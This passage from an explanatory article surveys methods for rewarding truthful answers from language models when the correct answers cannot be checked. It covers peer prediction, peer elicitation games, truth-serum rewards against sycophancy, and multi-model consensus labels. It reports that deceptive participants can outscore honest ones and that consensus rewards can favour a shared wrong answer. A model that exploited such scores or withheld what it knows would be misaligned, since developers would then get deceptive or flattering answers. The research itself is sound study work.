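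Scoring people only on the 5% of cases that are checked, and ignoring peer reports, would make honesty the best strategy without any such adjustment. Peer reports are most valuable when checks are impossible, but then nothing rules out equilibria in which reports carry no information. Waggoner and Chen mention another remedy, which is to include a few trusted participants who always answer honestly.

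### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to train and test language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model called the expert estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the improvement:

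log Pr(first answer, given the second answer) − log Pr(first answer)

The expert can be much weaker than the participants because it only has to judge whether one answer helps predict another. In the main training experiment, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

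However, three of the four participants that supplied the answers were honest, and the set of scored answers was fixed, so the model could not search for new answers that would exploit the score. In a separate test with four participants, deception scored higher than honesty when at least two of them were deceptive. With a smaller expert, honesty still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

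How well the scores tracked correctness also depended on the expert and the subject. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Across categories of questions, average score and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer would need some questions with known answers to find out whether the method works in a new subject.

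Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium if all the models have the same prior beliefs, and approximately an equilibrium if there are many models with varied beliefs. This is compatible with Waggoner and Chen's theorem because the models' information is related. If a very capable model has information that affects none of its peers' answers, the score gives the model no reason to reveal it.

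*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and Han, 2025) uses models built on different base systems to judge another model's output, and rewards the judges with a score based on a determinant. For two yes-or-no judges, this is the determinant of a table showing how often each pair of answers occurs. With the two barometers, the table's entries are 0.34, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.34, so the determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If either judge always gives the same answer, the determinant is zero. The paper proves that the models' strategies converge to a truthful equilibrium without retraining.

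*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum score as a reward to discourage a model from telling users what they want to hear. The unknown in its mathematical model is how often respondents give each answer, not which answer is correct. A respondent whose private signal points to a popular misconception would be honest to report that misconception.

### Agreement between different models

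A simpler approach is to treat the most common answer among several separately trained models as the label. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared this label with two others in a training experiment. A small model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 school math problems. Liu then trained it on solutions whose answers matched the label, and measured the change in its accuracy on a harder math test, in percentage points:

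| Source of the label | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own majority answer | +1.5 | +9.0 |
| Consensus of three other models | +4.5 | +8.5 |
| Correct answers | +5.5 | +10.5 |

The consensus of other models achieved about 80% of the gain from correct answers in both cases. It clearly beat the smaller model's own majority but had no advantage over the larger model's. Liu ran each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

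Other models help because they make different mistakes. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Even 0.47 is high. If four models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 0.8% of questions. Under Liu's formula, a correlation of 0.47 raises this to about 11%. When all four are wrong, the harm depends on how often they choose the same wrong answer.

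Liu's formula predicts the accuracy of the consensus to within about three percentage points on average. Its inputs are the models' accuracy, the correlation between their errors and how often their wrong answers coincide. Measuring these takes a few hundred questions with known answers, so the scorer still needs some outcomes. If the error rates are known, a scorer could also try the surrogate correction on the consensus label, but it fails if the forecaster being scored shares the panel's misconceptions.

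When all four models in Liu's panel agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on the harder math test but only 77% on graduate-level science questions. On six of the 198 science questions, all four gave the same answer and Liu's grader marked it wrong, though two of those were grading errors. In one of the other four, every model made the same mistake in setting up a problem about a particle accelerator and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Under a consensus reward, a fifth model that worked out the correct answer would score higher by answering 2,500.
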